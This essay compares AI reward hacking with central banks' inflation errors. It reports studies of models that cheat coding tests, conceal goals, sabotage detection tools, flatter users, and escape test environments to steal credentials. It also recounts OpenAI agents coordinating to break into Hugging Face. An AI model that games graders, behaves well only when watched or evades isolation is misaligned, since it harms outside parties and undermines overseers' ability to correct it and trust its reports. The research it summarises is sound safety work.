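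Some developers want to replace human judges with AI systems, possibly the trained model itself. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a judge and a trained model that adapt only to each other can settle on the same shortcuts, and concludes that such loops still need outside human preferences. In the terms used for Sargent's model of the Fed, the judge and the model could reach a self-confirming equilibrium, where the scores look right because nothing independent tests them.

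The size of the trained model also limits what the study supports. When Gao and colleagues compared trained models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the larger one did not overoptimize more than the smaller. This suggests that size alone need not make the problem worse. But they warned that neither model could deliberately manipulate the reward model, and that their formulas might not hold for models that could. Wolf and colleagues' trained model is smaller than both. Their results are good evidence about a responder that finds exploits by trial and error, but provide little evidence about one that could work out how its judge scores responses.

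Where a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can use the check itself as the reward. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as a separate stage of training, and places learned reward models mainly in the stage that deals with style and hard-to-quantify preferences. Reward models therefore matter most where developers have nothing like a gold model to check them against.

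## Exploits learned within a single training run

Where a program can check an answer, developers don't need a reward model, but they still need a proxy. In coding, the proxy is usually a set of tests that the model's program has to pass, and a program can pass them without doing its job. A model that learns to write such programs can do so thousands of times before anyone fixes the tests. In the experiments with refitted reward models, exploits mostly harmed the answers that training was meant to improve. The effect was wider in a study at Anthropic, where a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to hide its goals and sabotage its users' work.

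### How the model came to cheat

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) started with a pretrained model, which had learned to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. They made sure it knew of some exploits, then trained it on coding tasks they knew were exploitable, taken from Anthropic's real training runs.

In some runs, the researchers described the exploits to the model in the prompt. In others, they first trained it on synthetic documents, such as articles and blog posts, that discussed the exploits. The prompts in those runs didn't mention cheating, so the model had to apply what it had learned from the documents. It learned to cheat in both versions.

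This head start is the least natural part of the experiment, though ordinary training text also includes discussion of reward hacking. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2025 that training a model on documents that merely discuss reward hacking can make it do so more or less often, and that most of the change came within the first 64 steps.

Weaker models may not find the exploits at all without help. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers tried many kinds of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

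### What else changed

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tested the model on tasks unrelated to its coding exploits. Misbehaviour rose sharply on all of these tests at the point in training when the model learned to cheat. When the researchers asked about its goals, the model reasoned about concealing harmful ones in about half of its responses. When they asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Its tools were on average 65% as effective as those of a comparison model.

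Nobody had rewarded the model for any of this. According to the researchers, the model had learned from human writing that cheating goes with other bad conduct, so each update that reinforced cheating also moved the model towards the sort of character that cheats.

In Anthropic's experiment, a faulty measure of coding skill changed how the model behaved towards people who weren't measuring its coding. Inflation had no comparable effect on the people who responded to it. A shop that came to expect 6% inflation raised its prices faster, but it didn't start defrauding its suppliers. Long periods of high inflation do change other habits, such as how people save and write contracts, but these are ways of coping with inflation. Because the model changed during the run, anyone who waited until the end to repair the tests would be correcting a model that already behaved differently.

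### How reliably the damage spreads

The UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open-weight models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). The institute trained four models from two families, Olmo and GPT-OSS, on programming problems with three exploits. When the prompt described the exploits and told the models not to use them, all four still learned to cheat in most of the settings tried. When the models knew of the exploits only from synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

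The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. These are the four runs in which a model learned to cheat from documents alone:

| Model and run | Average over all tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

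Two runs of the same model could differ by 26 points on a single test, and one test accounted for most of the rise in misbehaviour. Some of the misbehaviour also had other causes. The smaller Olmo model drifted slightly towards misbehaviour even when the researchers removed the exploits from its training. In the larger Olmo and the larger GPT-OSS model, the documents raised misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen in their own work. In another version of the experiment, the larger GPT-OSS model learned to cheat and then misbehaved less than before. So learning an exploit can make a model behave worse in other ways, but how much worse depends on the model, its earlier training and chance.

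Golechha and colleagues also found signs that a developer watching a run could misread it. In some long runs, the reward collapsed almost to zero, and then the model learned to cheat again, more robustly than before. A developer who looked during the collapse might have concluded that the model had stopped cheating. In other runs, the model worked on an honest solution in its written reasoning and then submitted a cheat. This happened more often when the researchers penalized the model more heavily for drifting from its starting point, but they compared only a few runs, so the penalty may not be the cause.

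### Models that work for the grader

Anthropic later ran a larger version without synthetic documents. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's larger models, on 80 production environments (tasks with their tools and grading) that they knew were exploitable. They consider the result a plausible picture of what a real training run might produce if Anthropic had not worked hard to prevent reward hacking.

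In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' computers to get an answer key. It tampered with its own reward and gave advice on making biological weapons when a grader seemed likely to reward it. Before this training, the model never made unauthorized attacks. Yet in tests with no clear grader, the trained model seemed well behaved. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it had the goals of preserving itself, sabotaging research or gaining reward beyond the task at hand.

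The earlier model seemed to have acquired a bad character, while this one seemed to have the single aim of satisfying whatever was grading it and would do harm to achieve that. The second kind of model is harder to catch because it won't misbehave in an audit that doesn't reward misbehaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to measure such an aim. They make two copies of a model and train each on synthetic documents. One copy learns that graders reward a certain feature, such as a style of writing loops in code, while another authority, such as the user, prefers the opposite style. The other copy learns the reverse. Then both copies do the same tasks, and

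grader gap = how often the first copy uses the feature − how often the second copy does

If the first copy uses it in 80% of answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. The gap is zero for a model that ignores both the grader and the other authority, and negative for one that follows the other authority instead of the grader.

Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety group, applied this to several stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during the run, while gaps between pairs of authorities that didn't include the grader stayed near zero. By late in the run, the model's honesty also depended much more on what it expected the grader to reward. In one test, it had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool and could finish the task only by breaking that promise. As a check, the researchers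 measured a version of GPT-OSS 120B that another group had trained to cheat. Its gap for one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in a similarly trained Kimi model.

Such a model keeps the same aim but changes its behavior when the rules change, like the producers in Lucas's argument, who wanted the best price for their goods but behaved differently under 2% and 6% inflation. If the developer starts to penalize an exploit, the model stops using it, which looks like a successful correction. But the model may have learned only that the grader now checks for that exploit.

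### Closing an exploit

The most direct remedy is to keep the model from learning to cheat at all. When MacDiarmid and colleagues did this, the wider misbehaviour did not appear. But a developer has to spot the exploits in time, across a large and changing collection of tasks.

Developers can at least halt training while they investigate, whereas a central bank cannot pause an economy while it repairs its model. Anthropic halted training in 2026, according to statements quoted in *Anthropic has some alignment problems*. Most of its reinforcement learning resumed, but some high-risk environments stayed paused until staff could review them by hand. In others it installed an automatic monitor, adjusted so that training would not teach the model to evade it.

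Closing exploits after a model has learned to look for them is less effective. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 difficult repair tasks from three large open-source projects. The project copies used in such tasks sometimes still contain the later fix that the model is supposed to work out itself. Gui removed all traces of these fixes, blocked the internet and let the models read files but not change them. Each model tried each task three times.

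Nearly every model still searched for the answer. The models usually began honestly and started searching when they got stuck. Some looked for later versions of the project, then for deleted data, and finally for another copy elsewhere on the computer. They searched mostly on the harder tasks. On the ten tasks from two of the projects, MiniMax M3.1 Flash searched for the answer on nine, Kimi K3 on four and the older Kimi K2.7 on none. These counts exclude checks of installed software on one task, which an honest engineer would also have made. Claude Opus 4.8 did not search for the answer on any of the 20 tasks.

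None of these searches could succeed, and in at least one case the model gave up and worked out the repair itself. Gui's definition is also broad, counting a search through system folders as the most serious kind of attempt, though some of those searches may have been innocent. Gui believes the models learned this habit in training environments that leaked answers. Gui didn't train the models and so can't confirm this, but Qi and colleagues' before-and-after comparison makes it more plausible.

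Other evidence suggests that closing an exploit removes much of its benefit but not the model's tendency to look for exploits. According to Gui, the coding company Cursor found that one leading model had retrieved existing fixes in most of its successes on a benchmark. Blocking its access to the project's history and the web lowered its score substantially. Other audits found that models still tried shortcuts after losing network access, but tried fewer when prompts named the forbidden methods. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that learned exploits, like general skills, carry over to new tasks and help a model find further exploits faster. The Bank of England likewise expected companies to find substitutes for guaranteed bills if it controlled those bills. But companies had to set up each new arrangement, whereas a model that has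 learned to search for exploits can start on the next one within the same task.

### Safety training and a change of instructions

If a model has already learned to cheat, the developer can try to remove the resulting misbehavior with further training. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave such a model standard safety training, based on people's preferences between answers in ordinary chats. Afterwards the model behaved well in tests that resembled chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools. This is arguably worse than visible failure, because a developer who tested only conversations would have believed the training had worked. Safety training on more varied situations was effective.

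The easiest remedy was to leave the exploits open and add a line to the prompt during training that presented cheating as acceptable. The model cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its misbehaviour elsewhere was 75–90% lower than without the line. A locksmith who breaks into a shop to test the locks for its owner learns how to break in, but has no reason to think of it as burglary. Similarly, a model that cheats with permission need not become inclined to cheat people.

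Researchers call this inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested a related use of it in four settings and found that models learned less of an unwanted behaviour when the training prompts explicitly asked for it. Golechha and colleagues got less clear results when they trained the smaller Olmo model with six different instructions, ranging from a request to cheat to a warning against it. Olmo learned to cheat under all six, and misbehaviour on two of the main tests was highest with the prompts meant to protect the model.

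Even where it works, inoculation mainly limits how far the damage spreads from exploits that nobody has caught. It doesn't correct the proxy, so the coding tests still reward programs that don't do what they're supposed to, and the developer still has a model that is good at writing them.

### Teaching reasons

An AI developer can also try to change its model's aims, while a central bank has to take the aims of the people responding to its policy as given. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how well this works.

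In tests built around fictional dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier Anthropic model, could achieve a goal or avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. It did so 22% of the time. The researchers traced this mainly to a gap in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats and hardly covered tool use.

They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples, some 30 million tokens, in which an AI faced a very similar dilemma and behaved well. The rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values, and the rate fell to 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, the rate reached about 1%.

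A different kind of data did as well with 3 million tokens. In these examples, a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice that followed Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should act and why. The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to match the constitution more closely before they used it. When they skipped that step, the misbehaviour rate was much higher, at 19%.

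On an automated audit covering a wider range of misconduct, the model trained on advice also did better than the models trained on dilemmas like those in the test. Training on those dilemmas improved the test score but not the results of the separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on similar dilemmas, showed the same pattern. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

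This is Goodhart's law applied to the developer's own test. Once the developer trained on it, a low score was much weaker evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere, and the developer lost one way of noticing problems.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave admirably. Training on a large set of these lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through further reinforcement learning. But that training used environments designed to make the model harmless, so it did not test whether good character survives thousands of updates that reward cheating. The researchers say they do not believe their methods would prevent a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage it.

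### How often current models cheat

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published reward hacking rates for many of the leading models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which had 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. Gray Swan counts an agent as reward hacking if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. One agent, asked to free up shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

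According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of cases. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates. Differences this large between companies with comparable technology suggest that a developer's training choices strongly affect how often its models cheat.

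The rates also depend on the test. Some tests use coding problems that have no honest solution, so a model can only cheat or admit failure. On these problems, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organizations in April 2026, cheated 37.5% of the time, according to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's own report. When the prompt told it not to cheat, the rate was 20%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated 45% of the time, or 37.5% when told not to. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, Mythos Preview's rate fell from 13.3% to 3.8% with the same instruction, but Opus 4.6's rose from 24% to 31.6%.

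Low rates of reward hacking in tests are also weaker evidence than they seem if models are learning to satisfy whatever grades them, because a test is another grader. After one of its models misbehaved badly in an outside security test, Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment that severe. It has since added a test that models cannot solve by permitted means, and says that reward hacking gets harder to reduce as models advance.

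## Reversing an error: two disinflations and a withdrawn ChatGPT update

If a fault gets past a developer's tests, the developer can still withdraw the model and restore the previous one. OpenAI did so in April 2025, five days after it began to release a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. The Federal Reserve has had to undo two mistakes about inflation that lasted much longer. Correcting the first took a deep recession. Correcting the second has put few people out of work, but inflation is still well above the Fed's target in late 2026.

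Calling an error "recoverable" can mean that it can be stopped, that the system can be returned to its state before the error, or that people can be compensated for what they lost in the meantime. Stopping an error only prevents new damage, so a central bank can end an inflation and still leave prices, jobs and savings very different from what they would have been.

### The Volcker disinflation

American inflation fell from 13.6% in 1980 to 3.2% by 1983, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly. Unemployment rose from 5.7% in mid-1979 to 10.7% in late 1982, according to AIER, an economic research institute.

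The Fed needed two attempts to bring inflation down. According to Sablik's *Recession of 1981-82*, tight policy and new credit controls brought on a sharp recession in 1980, and the Fed eased as unemployment rose, as the public had seen it do throughout the 1970s. When the Fed tightened again and let its main interest rate approach 20%, the rate on ten-year government bonds also rose, from about 11% in October 1980 to more than 15% a year later. Investors may have expected the Fed to ease again. This time Volcker kept policy tight through a recession that lasted from July 1981 to November 1982, and by October 1982 inflation had fallen to 5%.

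Economists express the cost as a sacrifice ratio:

sacrifice ratio = output lost (% of one year's output) / fall in inflation (points)

Ball (1994), in *What Determines the Sacrifice Ratio?*, draws a line from output at the peak of inflation to output a year after inflation stops falling, and counts any shortfall below the line as lost. In the United States, smoothed inflation fell 8.8 points from a peak of 12.1% between early 1980 and late 1983. The country lost 1.8% of a year's output for each point, a sacrifice ratio of 1.8. The total loss was roughly 16% of a year's output, or about two months of production.

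Ball also reports a rougher estimate by Gregory Mankiw, who took 6% as the normal rate of unemployment. Between 1982 and 1985, unemployment exceeded that rate by a total of 9.5 points. If each point lowers output by 2%, the loss is 19%. Inflation on Mankiw's measure fell by 6.7 points, so the ratio is 2.8.

Ball draws his line by assuming that output was back to normal a year after the disinflation ended. If the recession lowered output permanently, the loss continues every year and the total grows without limit. Ball accepts that his method would then understate the output lost in every disinflation, but thinks it would still show which ones caused larger losses.

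### How hyperinflations stopped

Economists had expected disinflation to cost more. One widely cited estimate was that each percentage point would cost the United States $220 billion, or 8.8% of its annual output at the time. That is about three times Mankiw's ratio and nearly five times Ball's.

Sargent (1982), in *The Ends of Four Big Inflations*, used the Lucas critique to reject the estimate. In the models behind such estimates, firms and workers expect inflation because they have already seen it. Sargent argued that they expect it because the government's current and likely future policies give them good reason to. A few months of tight money won't change their expectations, but a binding change in how the government taxes, spends and creates money might end inflation quickly.

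In Austria, one of Sargent's examples, retail prices rose 110-fold between January 1921 and August 1922, as the government printed money to cover deficits that were typically more than half of its spending. Prices more than doubled in August 1922 and rose another 82% in September, then fell 8% in October.

The Austrian crown had steadied in late August 1922, when the League of Nations began serious talks about rescuing Austria's finances. At that point nobody had published any terms, and Austria was still printing money. Under the agreement that followed, Austria received an international loan and promised to balance its budget, gradually dismiss 100,000 state employees and set up a central bank that could not finance the deficit. Between September 1922 and June 1924 the number of crowns in circulation more than tripled, yet retail prices rose by only about a fifth. Sargent attributes this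 to the gold, foreign currency and sound commercial loans that now backed the new notes. In Hungary, prices rose about 260-fold from January 1922 until the spring of 1924, when they stopped rising after a similar agreement.

The effect on jobs is less clear. The number of Austrians receiving unemployment benefit rose from 8,700 in December 1921 to 167,000 in March 1923, then fell to 76,000 by that November. Some of the rise came before prices stopped rising, and Sargent could not separate the effect of ending inflation from that of losing an empire. The same table shows more than 200,000 people on relief in early 1926, after inflation had ended. Hungary's unemployment figures begin only after prices had stabilized. The economist Marshall Steinbaum, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read*, dismissed Sargent's account as "terrible history and questionable economics".

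Ball's study of more ordinary inflations partly supports Sargent. Faster disinflations reduced output less per point of inflation removed, but 27 of the 28 episodes with quarterly data involved some loss of output. Losses were also smaller in countries with more flexible labour contracts, especially shorter ones. That suggests one reason why hyperinflations can stop so abruptly. When prices double in a month, few people sign a three-year wage agreement in the local currency, so when inflation ends, few contracts still have future inflation built into them, whereas many in the United States did in 1980.

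### The inflation that began in 2021

American inflation fell faster after 2022 than under Volcker. According to Macro Concordance, it fell from its peak of 9.1% in June 2022 to 3% by mid-2023, or about half a percentage point a month. Between 1980 and 1983, it fell by an average of 0.3 points a month. The Niskanen Center dates the turning points differently but also finds that the later fall was about twice as fast.

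The disinflation hardly hurt employment. The Irish Times' *Central bankers see ‘immaculate disinflation’ within reach* (2024) reports that American unemployment was 3.6% in 2023, a 50-year low, and that forecasters expected only 4% the following year. In *Tradeoffs over Rate Cycles*, Forbes, Ha and Kose (2025) compare 24 advanced economies and find that the typical sacrifice ratio in this disinflation was the lowest of any period since 1970. In the median country, inflation fell 8.5 points from its peak, and the lost output was 0.4% of a year's GDP.

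A low sacrifice ratio, the output lost per percentage point of inflation reduced, can make a late correction look better than it was. Suppose one central bank acts early, brings inflation down from 5% to 2% and loses 1.5% of a year's output. Another waits until inflation reaches 9%, brings it down to 2% and loses 2.1%. The first has a ratio of 0.5 and the second 0.3, although the second country lost more output and also had higher prices. Forbes and colleagues find that central banks that started late had lower ratios mainly because inflation had further to fall, and that the delay saved no output.

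They also find that central banks with more credibility had smaller output losses, larger falls in inflation and smaller rises in prices. These are only associations, but they fit the American history. Volcker had to convince people that the Fed would not give up, whereas by 2022 the Fed already had most of that trust. If credibility did reduce the losses, the recession of 1981–82 made the later disinflation easier by helping to build that trust. Luck may have helped too, since pandemic shortages eased in the same months and some of the inflation might have gone away whatever the Fed did.

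The Fed has still not finished bringing inflation down. According to Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026), the Fed's preferred measure of inflation was 3.8% in October 2026, up from 3.6% in September. Without food and energy it was 3.3%, the highest in three years. (Consumer price inflation, the measure that peaked at 9.1%, has no annual figure for October 2026 because the October 2025 figure is missing [Cameron, *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms*, 2026].) In September the Fed raised interest rates for the first time since July 2023, and its chair, Kevin Warsh, said that inflation "is too high and has been for too long" (Xinhua, *U.S. Fed announces 1st interest rate hike in over 3 years*, 2026). In late November markets expected another rise at its 8–9 December meeting.

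Some of this inflation is new, caused by energy prices and tariffs rather than left over from 2021. Fed officials disagree about whether it is temporary, as they did in 2021. Unemployment remains low, and Fed officials project 4.1% for 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) also report that long-run inflation expectations were still consistent with 2% in September. But Ma (2026), in *The Fed’s battle against inflation risks turning into a forever war*, quotes a complaint that inflation has been above 2% for almost six years. Trust in the target may eventually erode if this continues.

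### What lower inflation did not repair

Even if inflation returned to 2% tomorrow, prices would not return to their earlier level. They rose 22% in five years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer prices up 22.0 percent over 5 years ending October 2026*. Inflation of 2% a year would have raised them by 10.4% over the same period, so they are now about 10.5% higher than they would have been. The Fed does not plan to reverse that extra rise. Pushing prices down by a tenth would require years of falling wages and prices, and would create new losers among people with debts.

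Savers and lenders bear much of this loss. Someone who kept $10,000 in cash over those five years can now buy only what $8,200 would have bought at the start, while a homeowner with a fixed-rate mortgage repays it in dollars that are worth less. The German hyperinflation was the extreme case. By the time it ended, one prewar gold mark was worth a trillion paper marks. A family with 100,000 marks in savings had a ten-millionth of a gold mark left, and the return to stable prices did not restore what they had lost.

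Disinflation itself redistributes wealth. A business that borrowed for ten years at 15% in late 1981 may have counted on high inflation to shrink the debt. When inflation fell to 3%, it owed far more in real terms than it had expected.

The job losses under Volcker fell mostly on goods producers, which employed 30% of American workers but accounted for 90% of the job losses in 1982. At the end of that year, unemployment was 22% in home building and 24% in car manufacturing. These workers had not caused the inflation or gained especially from it. The national unemployment rate fell to 8% within a year of its peak, but that was still well above the mid-1979 rate. Schelde-Andersen (1992), in *OECD Country Experiences with Disinflation*, notes that unemployment in Europe stayed high long after growth had recovered.

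The American correction also hurt other countries. *What Have We Learned about Disinflation?* (1983) describes a great loss of output and jobs throughout the world. Several Latin American governments had borrowed heavily in dollars at interest rates that rose with American ones. In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not meet its payments, and a debt crisis spread across the region for most of the decade. High American interest rates were only one cause of the crisis, and lowering them did not end it.

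### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI had already released several updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong with the next one. Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to flatter and agree with its users. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight, covering such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also included fresher data and changes to memory.

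Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer two points higher. With a weight of 20% on thumbs, the honest answer leads by

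0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4

With a weight of 40%, it trails by 0.2. Two changes that each shift 20% of the weight would both pass if a developer tested them separately, but together they would produce a model that flatters.

The update generally did well on OpenAI's formal tests, including those of behaviour. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users with those of people using the old version, and the users seemed to like the update. Such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things, so OpenAI was checking the model partly with the kind of signal it had just trained it on. In Meta's trial of its twelfth chat model, a fall in engagement exposed a fault that the reward model had missed. OpenAI's trial did not expose the update's flattery, because people often enjoy being flattered.

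Before each release, experienced OpenAI staff spend time talking to the new model, and this time some of them said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name flattery, and several were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, although its published rules for model behaviour discourage it and its researchers were studying related problems. Despite the staff's vague concerns, OpenAI released the update because the numbers were good and trial users liked it, a decision it later said was wrong.

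The rest took less than a week:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began the release, and completed it the next day.
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of monitoring usage and feedback, OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the flattery.
- **Monday 28 April:** It began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.
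- **Tuesday 29 April:** Free users had the old version back by morning. Paying users were due to get it later that day, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whom The Decoder (2025) cites.

Users had noticed the change and complained. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes someone who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for encouragement to go hungry, which it gave. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also reports that the model endorsed harmful ideas. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning for a company to release a model whose goals so clearly differed from those the company wanted.

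OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, says that the company relied too much on short-term feedback and neglected how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The company has since added tests for flattery to its release process and committed to blocking a release based on staff judgements, even when the numbers look good. The second change may prove more valuable, because a person who finds a model odd can notice a fault that nobody has thought to measure.

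### What a developer can restore

A saved model is a file of numbers, and a developer who reloads it with the same instructions and settings gets the same model as before. The restored model has no memory of the version that replaced it. Investors in 1981, by contrast, remembered that the Fed had given up the year before, and their doubts probably made the second attempt more damaging to the economy.

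OpenAI could also restore the old version without knowing exactly what had gone wrong. The diagnosis it published days later was still tentative. A central bank, by contrast, has to decide how far to raise interest rates and for how long, using a model of the economy that may be the source of the mistake.

A developer can rerun its tests as well. It can put the same questions to both versions, write a new test for flattery and apply it to every model it has saved, or repeat the training with one change left out. Economists can't rerun 2021 with higher interest rates. They can only simulate it, as Forbes and colleagues did when they used the Fed's model of the economy to study late and early rate rises. The Fed could go back to its estimates from 2000, but households and firms have changed since then.

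OpenAI also corrected its error much faster than the Fed did. It recognized the fault in three days and removed it in about two more. The Fed took a year just to start raising rates, partly because its refitted Phillips curve was misleading, and inflation has still not returned to 2%.

### When restoring a model is not enough

All these advantages depend on somebody noticing the fault. The flattery was easy to notice because it appeared in ordinary answers and about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Complaints from users helped to expose the problem, which their clicks had helped to create. Rising prices are just as easy to notice. But a model that behaves well whenever it expects someone to be grading it would give users little to complain about. The coding model that Anthropic trained to cheat behaved well in tests that resembled chats, but misbehaved when it worked as an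 agent. If OpenAI's update had contained a fault like that, OpenAI could still have restored the old version from its saved copy, but would have had no reason to do so.

For a rollback to work, the earlier model also has to be sound. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time before this update. It described the restored version only as more balanced, and kept working on fixes. If a fault enters early in training and nobody finds it for a year, every copy saved in that time contains it. The developer must then give up a year of improvements or try to train the fault out, but in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, further training did not rescue badly overoptimized models.

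Reversing an error also gets harder with time because people make plans around it. OpenAI gave up only one update, which was a few days old. After a year, other companies would have built products on the faulty model and customers would have arranged their work around it, much as American firms and unions had signed contracts that assumed high inflation. A developer that has published a model for anyone to download can't withdraw it at all, because other people have copies.

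Restoring an earlier model also does not undo what the withdrawn one has already done. OpenAI acknowledged that many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Anyone who had left a job, stopped a treatment or ended a relationship because a flattering model approved of the idea was in the same position on 30 April as on 28 April. OpenAI has not published a count of such cases, and one would be hard to make. A model that only produces text can cause this kind of harm only through people who act on what it says, but an agent with access to computers can cause it directly, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into another company's systems.

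## OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, during a hacking test called ExploitGym. In each task, the agent must use a named flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag. A scoring program checks the flag, so the score is a proxy for hacking skill. Some tasks seem to be impossible, although the test's designers did not intend this. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model.

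In early July OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstruct what the agents did. The three work for METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risks, and spent six days at OpenAI. Agents that were stuck, usually on impossible tasks, looked for ways to cheat and noticed traces of other agents in software they shared. On 8 July some began leaving messages there. About 1,200 agents used the main message board over the next five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

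According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and some private data, and copied four private collections of code. They also misused accounts on other companies' services. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customers. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced a breach on 16 July. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until 20 July.

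### Hundreds of copies of one model

About 95% of the seven hundred agents were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Whatever leads one copy to attack is likely to lead the others to attack too. A large group is usually easier to correct for than a single responder because its members change course at different points, but these agents probably lacked that variation.

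Statisticians have a formula for how many independent responders a correlated group is worth, in the sense that their average would vary just as much:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

700 agents count as about 10 independent agents if the correlation between them is 0.1, and as about 2 if it is 0.5. Nobody has measured the correlation among OpenAI's agents, but it was probably high. Wijk and colleagues followed 533 agents that were already using the board before the attack. About 20% were taking part on the morning of 11 July, when one agent confirmed a way to read Hugging Face's files. The share soon passed 90%, though some agents may have joined only briefly.

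The message board partly explains this. Currency traders also copy one another, and the board let any agent use a discovery as soon as another had posted it. One agent that was running out of computing budget passed its notes to an agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which then organized hundreds of others. Being copies of one another probably helped the agents too. They often understood messages that seemed too terse for an outsider to follow, perhaps because they shared the same training and had similar tasks.

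The agents also cooperated more than currency traders do, which made the 700 of them more like one large trader than a crowd of small ones. The small traders in Corsetti and colleagues' model couldn't coordinate, whereas OpenAI's agents assigned one another work, and Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of free-riding. A currency trader would hardly take a loss so that rivals could profit, but some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could help only the others. One agent that still had a very large budget agreed to end its run early, after noting that its own chances were already poor.

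The agents did not agree on everything. Some overwrote each other's work, and at least one refused to take part because it judged the attack malicious. The agents' circumstances mattered as much as the model they shared. Only a small fraction of them found the board, and 93% of the tasks discussed there were among the 198 that no model has solved.

Correlated responses can also make correction easier. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all work with the research model, and that one decision removed about 95% of the responders. Retraining a model likewise changes every future copy of it, whereas a central bank has to persuade millions of firms and households. But withdrawing a model does not remove what its copies have left behind. On 19 July, agents from a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had stored, and used them to regain control of the shared software.

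### The search for the scorer

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. They could have scored perfectly by submitting these flags, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check a record of their work and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. Much of what followed, including the attack on another company, was an attempt to get around a rule that did not exist. As in Lucas's argument, the agents acted on the rule they expected, which was stricter than the real one.

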